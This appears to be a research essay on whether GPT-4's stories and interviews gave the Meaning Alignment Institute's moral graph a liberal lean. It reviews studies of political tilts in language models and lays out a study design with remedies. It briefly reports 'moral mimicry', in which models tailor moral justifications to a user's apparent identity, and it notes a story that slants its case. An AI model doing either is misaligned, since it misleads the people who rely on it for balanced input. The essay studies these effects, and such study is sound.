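The story's narrator used to stick to routines and follow role models but often felt "exhausted and uninspired." Then a chat with a friend about astronomy excites the narrator, who happily spends hours on research with "no need for discipline or force." The narrator concludes that curiosity is a more enjoyable and sustainable way to grow.

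Much of what a traditional parent might care about was already missing when GPT-4 began the story. The parent asked about behavior, but the discipline card is about achievement, and neither card mentions what a child owes his parents. Once achievement is the shared purpose, discipline is compared with curiosity as a way of motivating people, and curiosity has an obvious advantage there.

The story then goes further than the notes. According to the notes, curiosity can do more than discipline alone, which leaves room for both. In the story, discipline exhausts the narrator, who no longer needs it. The definition of "wiser" requires the narrator to outgrow discipline, but the model added the exhaustion, which is not in the notes and gives voters an extra reason to choose curiosity.

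The story also fits the scenario poorly. Its narrator is apparently an adult choosing how to spend free time, while the boy already spends hours on something that interests him. His parent might reasonably wonder whether spending more time on it would get the homework done.

The opposite story is just as easy to tell. A woman follows every new interest, buying a telescope, a violin and oil paints, but becomes good at nothing. Then a strict violin teacher makes her practice scales every morning. After a year she can play the music she loves, and she realizes that curiosity had only gotten her started. Many liberals might say she became wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues print no story in this direction.

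They compare their stories to deliberative democracy, in which people hear reasons before they vote. The comparison has some merit, because we would learn less from a vote between two bare titles than from a vote on an explained change. But deliberation normally includes the case for both sides, and this printed story gives only the case for curiosity.

### Curiosity or good manners

Political scientists have long used similar choices to measure authoritarianism, a preference for obedience and conformity over independence. Since 1992, the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, has asked which quality in each of these pairs is more important for a child to have:

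- independence or respect for elders
- curiosity or good manners
- obedience or self-reliance
- being considerate or being well behaved

Respect for elders, good manners, obedience and being well behaved count as the authoritarian answers. Researchers like these questions because they don't mention politics, yet the answers are related to it. The parties differed little on them at first, but white Americans who give the authoritarian answers have since become more Republican. Many Black Americans also give these answers but vote for Democrats, so comparing only by party can hide some of the disagreement.

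Discipline differs somewhat from good manners or obedience, and a self-reliant child needs some of it. But a parent who wants a son to "behave properly" seems likely to choose the second quality in the last pair. Survey researchers treat such answers as differences between people and don't assume that those who choose curiosity are wiser. The moral graph, however, has an arrow to curiosity from a value that many of the parents who don't choose curiosity would probably prefer.

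### What language models tend to value

GPT-4 may have written this story only because it was instructed to make curiosity look like a gain. A more general tilt would require the model to favor some moral foundations over others, either in the pairs it chooses or in how well it tells each story. Researchers have tested many language models for such preferences, with mixed results.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) gives the clearest evidence of a liberal pattern. Kirgis had 21 models rate how wrong the behavior was in 116 short scenes, such as a girl taking the car after curfew against her father's orders. A nationally representative sample of Americans had rated the same scenes. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less severely. The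 gap was largest for loyalty. OpenAI's models rated loyalty violations as especially mild, and those released after GPT-3.5 Turbo, including GPT-4 Turbo, formed a distinct group.

Kirgis also found that, for almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings. On this evidence, replacing GPT-4 with a newer model could make a tilt worse. But *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models matched human moral and political values more closely.

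A direct comparison with liberals and conservatives gave a different result. In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) gave moral statements to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a DeepSeek chat model and an uncensored version of the open-source model Vicuna. They compared the answers with those from Graham and colleagues' 2009 paper, whose participants included 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives. The table shows how much more strongly the models agreed with the statements than each group did, in points on a six-point scale. The last row is calculated from the others.

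| Foundation | Compared with liberals | Compared with conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.18 | +0.73 |
| Fairness | +0.29 | +0.97 |
| Loyalty | +0.95 | +0.66 |
| Authority | +1.30 | +0.48 |
| Purity | +1.70 | +0.65 |
| Average | +0.88 | +0.70 |

The models agreed with every moral foundation more than liberals or conservatives did, and Smith-Vaniz and colleagues found no consistent lean toward either group. In relative terms, the models looked more like conservatives, because they scored above conservatives by similar amounts on most foundations but above liberals mainly on authority, purity and loyalty. When the researchers told the models to answer as a conservative, the answers differed significantly from the models' default answers only on fairness.

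The theory associates equal weight on all five foundations with conservatives, but a model that agrees with nearly every statement will also score about equally on all five, so these scores don't mean that the models were conservative. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues note that the models may simply tend to agree. Kirgis's scenes are less open to this problem, because a general tendency to call things wrong would have raised the ratings for disloyalty as well as cruelty.

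In *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, to rank the five foundations by importance. All seven put care first and fairness second. But a model's stated priorities may not match what it writes in a story.

Neuman and colleagues also compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained only to predict text, with a version trained further as an assistant. On a right-wing authoritarianism scale from 8 to 72, the base model scored 68 and the assistant 40. This suggests that training a model to be a helpful assistant can weaken its support for authority. But the base model's score is hard to trust because its answers were contradictory. It also scored as liberal as possible on a set of Pew Research Center questions while strongly agreeing with sexist statements.

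Neuman and colleagues don't think the liberal tilt is an error. They suggest that it emerges when a model learns from an enormous range of human writing, and they compare it to the impartial viewpoint that John Rawls recommended for choosing principles of justice. They acknowledge that the training data are incomplete and unrepresentative. Even if they are right, the tilt would be a problem for the moral graph, which is supposed to get its authority from the participants' judgments and not from preferences in a model's training data.

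*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, including GPT-4, with the revised moral foundations questionnaire, which has an item on whether children should be taught to be loyal to their country. All 20 models, half of them Chinese, answered more like the 515 American participants than the 517 Chinese ones. The comparison doesn't separate liberal Americans from conservative ones, so it is more relevant to a worldwide moral graph than to the 2023 trial.

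*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons models give, and giving reasons is closer to what an interviewer or storyteller does. It used 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Autonomy was the most common value in explanations by both models and human commenters, but it made up 22.3% of the values models mentioned, compared with 5.5% for the commenters. Part of the difference may arise because a few models answered repeatedly, while the human comments came from many people. Still, a model with this tendency could easily turn a message about obeying God into a card about following one's own beliefs.

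*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* mentions evidence of "moral mimicry", in which models adapt their moral justifications to a user's apparent identity. An interviewer that did this might word a conservative's card in more conservative terms, which would work against a liberal lean.

Results for newer models are harder to describe as a liberal or conservative lean. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2, choose the worse of two moral violations. In the combined results, four of the five ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people do. Authority ranked near the bottom, but purity came second or third, ahead of fairness.

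These rankings were unstable. Wasson and colleagues divided the violations into six sets by severity, which gave 30 combinations of set and model. In 26 of them, reversing the order of the two options changed the results. In one case, the reversal moved physical harm from worst to second least bad in Grok's ranking. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers. If GPT-4 was similarly sensitive, the order in which it received two values cards might have affected which one it presented as wiser.

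### How much of a lean could arise without the voters

Klingefjord and colleagues admit that GPT-4's biases can enter through the stories, and they call for more work on how far a convincing story can sway participants. In principle, the stories could produce the entire lean. Suppose voters have no preference between binding and individualizing values, and 70% of voters in each party approve any well-told story. If the model writes 16 stories that move toward individualizing values and four that move toward binding ones, all 20 become arrows, and 80% run in the liberal direction. A bridging rule would accept all of them. With ten stories in each direction, the same voters would produce no lean.

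The model could also write equal numbers of stories but tell one kind slightly better. If each liberal story won 55% approval and each conservative one 45%, a simple majority rule would turn every liberal story into an arrow and reject every conservative one.

Nobody has published how many stories GPT-4 wrote in each direction, so the contribution could be anywhere between these extremes. Research on language models suggests that a tilt toward care and autonomy is more likely than one toward obedience, and the evidence is strongest for loyalty. But none of these studies had a model write transition stories, and a model that rates disloyalty as a minor offense may still write a moving story about a man who stands by his brother.

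The interview's effect is harder to detect. The graph can have an arrow from obedience only if obedience is on a card. If the interviewer turns obedience to God into acting on one's beliefs, or a leader's word into an older person's perspective, there may be few binding values left for voters to reject. The graph could then have hardly any arrows from binding to individualizing values and still give a chatbot little basis for giving obedience much weight.

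## How to test a set of value upgrades for a partisan lean

The voters, the stories and the interview could each give a moral graph a liberal lean, and the graph might look the same in all three cases. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to ask about each pair of values in both directions and record how each political group answered.

### A study with stories in both directions

Coders who don't know how anyone voted first label each values card as binding, individualizing, both or neither. Some coders should be liberal and some conservative, since a card such as "Faith-anchored personal growth" could count as a value about purity or about personal conscience. If the coders also label participants' first messages, researchers can count how often obedience or loyalty disappears during the interview.

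The researchers then pair binding cards with individualizing ones and have Democrats, Republicans and a language model each write stories in both directions. In one story, a parent moves from discipline to curiosity, and in another, from curiosity to discipline. Before the vote, separate readers rate how vivid each story is and how unhappy the narrator seems at the start, so that the researchers can drop badly matched pairs. If discipline exhausts one narrator, for example, curiosity should exhaust the other just as much.

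Stories should be assigned to participants at random. In the 2023 trial, Klingefjord and colleagues gave participants the stories closest to their own values, so Republicans and Democrats may have read different ones. In the new study, each person could read six stories, three in each direction. Each story should come from a different pair, because people who read both versions may remember their first answer and try to be consistent. A few extra stories about moves within one kind of value, such as from one form of care to another, would show how readily people approve when care and authority aren't competing.

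The researchers report the votes by party and by ideology. They should also ask some participants the same questions again a week later. OpenAI reported that many teams in its grant program found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day. If many people switch answers at random, a group may look indifferent between two values when its members are only guessing.

### What each view predicts

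For each group, let d be the difference between two shares:

d = (share saying "wiser" for binding-to-individualizing stories) − (share saying "wiser" for the reverse stories)

It runs from −1 to 1. A positive d means that the group favors moves toward care and fairness, and a negative d means that it favors moves toward loyalty, authority and purity. (This d is unrelated to the constant in PageRank and to Cohen's d.)

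The table gives an invented example of each possible result. In each cell with two percentages, the first is approval of moves toward individualizing values and the second is approval of moves toward binding ones. The last column assumes equal numbers of liberals and conservatives.

| Result | Liberals | d | Conservatives | d | Whole crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 72%, 32% | 0.40 | 68%, 33% | 0.35 | 70%, 32.5% |
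| Breadth asymmetry | 85%, 30% | 0.55 | 55%, 50% | 0.05 | 70%, 40% |
| Mirror-image values | 70%, 25% | 0.45 | 25%, 70% | −0.45 | 47.5%, 47.5% |
| Persuasive stories | 80%, 78% | 0.02 | 79%, 80% | −0.01 | 79.5%, 79% |

In the first two rows, 70% of the crowd approves of the move toward individualizing values, so a graph built from those votes would contain the same arrow in both cases. Only the separate values of d show that conservatives share the liberals' preference in the first case and have almost no preference in the second.

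In the last row, people approve of nearly any story they read. If the model had written only the story that moves toward care, the parties would have appeared to agree overwhelmingly, even though the reverse story would have done equally well.

Earlier data can be used to forecast d roughly. If everyone who rejects a move accepts its reverse, the approval rates calculated from the questionnaire averages give a d of 0.70 for liberals and 0.22 for conservatives on the relevance items, and 0.78 and 0.02 on the agreement items. The agreement figures are close to pure breadth asymmetry. Lee and Feldman's true-self ratings suggest mirror images instead, at about 0.32 for liberals and −0.22 for conservatives, although the liberal and conservative changes they tested were not reversals of each other.

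Real results will probably fall between the rows, so the researchers should publish their cutoffs before they collect votes. Otherwise, different writers could describe the same conservative d of 0.20 as weak convergence or a strong asymmetry.

A conservative d near zero may mean that each conservative is open to both kinds of move, as the breadth argument assumes, or that half firmly prefer authority and the other half firmly prefer care. Since each participant reads three stories in each direction, researchers can estimate how much individual preferences vary within a group. Wide variation would suggest a divided group rather than an open-minded one.

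Comparing d across stories written by the model, by Republicans and by Democrats would show how much the model contributes to the lean. If d is large for the model's stories but small for the others, the lean comes mostly from the model's writing.

### What the 2023 votes can and can't settle

The 71 candidate arrows that the Meaning Alignment Institute considered had at most about 21 votes each on average, or about 10 per party if everyone was a Democrat or a Republican. The 95% margin of error for a share near one half is

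1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10) ≈ 0.31

or 31 percentage points. If six of ten Republicans approved of a move, true Republican support could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 90%. For the difference between the two parties on one arrow, the margin is about 44 points, so even a very large disagreement could go unnoticed.

Pooling all 1,500 votes, 750 per party, lowers the margin of error for a party's average approval to about 3.6 points if all votes are independent. One person's three votes probably aren't independent, and in the worst case, where each participant gives the same answer three times, the margin is about 6.2 points. That is still small enough to detect a sizable gap.

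Only pairs that compare a binding value with an individualizing one can show a partisan lean. If 20 of the 71 pairs were of this kind, each party would have about 210 relevant votes, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Nobody has published the number of such pairs.

A pooled analysis should also compare the parties on the same stories. Suppose both parties approve of 60% of stories about faith and 80% of stories about autonomy. If two-thirds of the stories Republicans read are about faith, compared with one-third for Democrats, average approval will be about 67% among Republicans and 73% among Democrats. The parties will seem to differ even though they approve of each kind of story at the same rate.

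It is unclear whether outsiders can do this analysis with the released data. They would need the voter's party, the story and the answer for every vote. The institute's team had this information, because it searched the votes for cases where a Republican and a Democrat agreed on a third value. In its report, the institute announces open data about the participants and an export of the graph, but doesn't say whether the export gives the voter's party for each vote.

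The way the graph stores votes could also be an obstacle. Klingefjord and colleagues formally define an edge as a record that a user thinks one value is wiser than another. A file with only those records would leave out the "no" and "not sure" answers, which are needed to calculate an approval rate.

Researchers could not calculate d, even from complete records, if participants saw most pairs in only one direction. The first report lists "a decrease" in wisdom as a possible answer, so researchers could subtract the share who chose it from the share who chose an increase. Comparing the result between parties would be a useful first step, but it can't replace the two-direction test, because everyone who answered had just read a case for the move and none against it.

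A new study could estimate d within 5 points for each of two political groups with about 1,000 people. Each group would need about 770 votes in each direction. At six stories per person, that is around 260 people, or perhaps 500 with a generous allowance for the similarity of each person's answers. Estimating d within 10 points for each of 40 separate pairs would take about 31,000 votes from more than 5,000 people.

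### Which conservatives take part

The 2023 sample was matched to the country by political affiliation, so it had a realistic share of Republicans, but those Republicans may not have resembled the ones who never join an online panel. The two groups could differ in religion, trust in technology, or whether they are conservative mainly on economic or social issues.

Suppose, as an invented example, that d is −0.20 among conservatives who attend church every week and 0.25 among other conservatives. If weekly churchgoers are 20% of the panel's conservatives but 40% of conservatives nationally, the panel's d for conservatives is 0.16, while the true figure is 0.07. The panel would make conservatives look closer to liberals than they are, even though every participant answered honestly.

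Researchers can correct for an unrepresentative sample by recording church attendance and giving underrepresented groups more weight. The correction fails if churchgoers who take paid surveys differ from those who don't, so it would be wise to recruit some participants by mail or through congregations and compare their answers with those of the paid survey takers.

The Meaning Alignment Institute warned in its design document that the interview could favor some participants, because asking for values instead of preferences requires more introspection. It also worried that people who are less educated or less fluent in English might end up with worse cards or give up. A study should therefore report how many people in each group finish the interview and how many reject their card.

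Other alignment research shows that raters' politics can affect the finished model. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each participant rated five chatbot responses to gender-related prompts. Conservatives rated the responses about 28% higher than liberals did on sensitivity and 27% higher on emotional awareness. These percentages come from a regression on ordered answers and probably describe odds, not points on the scale. Politics made no clear difference to ratings of toxicity, helpfulness or stereotyping.

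Ali and colleagues then trained separate versions of seven language models on liberal and conservative ratings, using equal numbers of each. The versions trained on liberal ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness. This doesn't show that the liberal raters were better judges, because another model, GPT-4o mini, did the scoring. If its scoring reflects liberals' idea of emotional awareness, it will favor models trained on their ratings. The result does show that a political difference among raters can survive training and change how a model behaves.

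Ali and colleagues tried to recruit a politically balanced sample, but they list conservatives and older adults among the groups they underrepresented.

### What each remedy preserves and costs

If the test finds a lean that the designers want to reduce, they can change the rule that turns votes into arrows. The next table applies several rules to the four invented results. "Leave open" means the graph gets an arrow only if d clearly favors the same direction in both groups.

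| Rule | Convergence | Breadth asymmetry | Mirror-image values | Persuasive stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, two-thirds or bridging | Arrow to individualizing | Arrow to individualizing | No arrow | Arrows both ways |
| Separate graph for each group | Same arrow in both graphs | Same arrow in both graphs | Opposite arrows | Arrows both ways in both graphs |
| Leave open | Arrow to individualizing | No arrow | No arrow | No arrow |

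A two-thirds rule needs no information about anyone's politics, and it protects any minority larger than a third, including groups the designers never thought to ask about. But it makes the graph sparser, and its results are erratic when there are few voters. With 21 votes per arrow, a move that 60% of the population supports would reach two-thirds about 35% of the time, while a move with 70% support would fall short about 28% of the time.

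Bridging prevents either party from outvoting the other, which matters most when crowds are unbalanced. It needs more votes than a simple majority rule because each party must reliably produce its own majority. If 55% of conservatives accept a move and ten of them vote, the chance of at least six approvals is only about 50%. Bridging also leaves the lean in place when conservatives mildly approve, as the table shows.

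Bridging two parties also does not help a minority with members in both. OpenAI reports that every session of the Collective Dialogues project included a few people who thought it wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. Majority voting produced results these people strongly opposed, and a rule based on party would not have helped them if they came from both parties.

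One response is to let people show how strongly they feel. Inclusive.AI, another team in the OpenAI program, gave participants voting tokens to spread across statements. It found that people see a method as fairer and more democratic if it shows how strongly they feel and gives everyone an equal say. But counting intensity would increase the moral graph's lean under breadth asymmetry, because liberals have the firmer preference in that case.

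Separate graphs preserve each group's own idea of growing wiser, which would matter if the groups held opposite values. Klingefjord and colleagues mention personalized models as one option for conflicts that no shared value can resolve. But the institute wanted one model that both Republicans and Democrats could consider wise, partly because it feared that each party would tune its own model to defeat the other's. Someone would also have to decide which graph applies to each user. For example, the girl in the abortion scenario says she is a Christian, which doesn't reveal her politics.

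Separate graphs for liberals and conservatives would not remove most disagreement either. Ali and colleagues measured how consistently people with the same politics rated toxicity, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Liberals scored 0.39 and conservatives 0.33, so a conservative graph could still conflict with the views of many conservatives.

Leaving contested pairs open avoids presenting one side's ranking as everyone's. The institute already proposes this for cycles, and would also erase the related votes. But under breadth asymmetry no cycle would appear, so the designers would have to measure d for each group to learn that the pair was contested.

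Under this remedy, a group with no preference can block a ranking that another group cares about, and the chatbot's earlier training may then determine its behavior instead. Discarding disputed judgments also wastes information. When Ali and colleagues trained models only on responses that all raters had scored identically, toxicity fell about a sixth as much as when they used every rating. This may be partly because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, which left little training data.

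Designers could reduce that waste by storing each group's votes on a contested pair instead of erasing them. A chatbot could then tell the parent that people disagree about whether starting with discipline or curiosity is wiser, and ask what worries the parent most about the boy's behavior.

If people approve of almost any story, changing the voting rule won't help much. The designers could instead show the two opposite stories side by side and ask which person became wiser, with "both" and "neither" as answers. Participants would have more to read, but they would see a case for each value before choosing.
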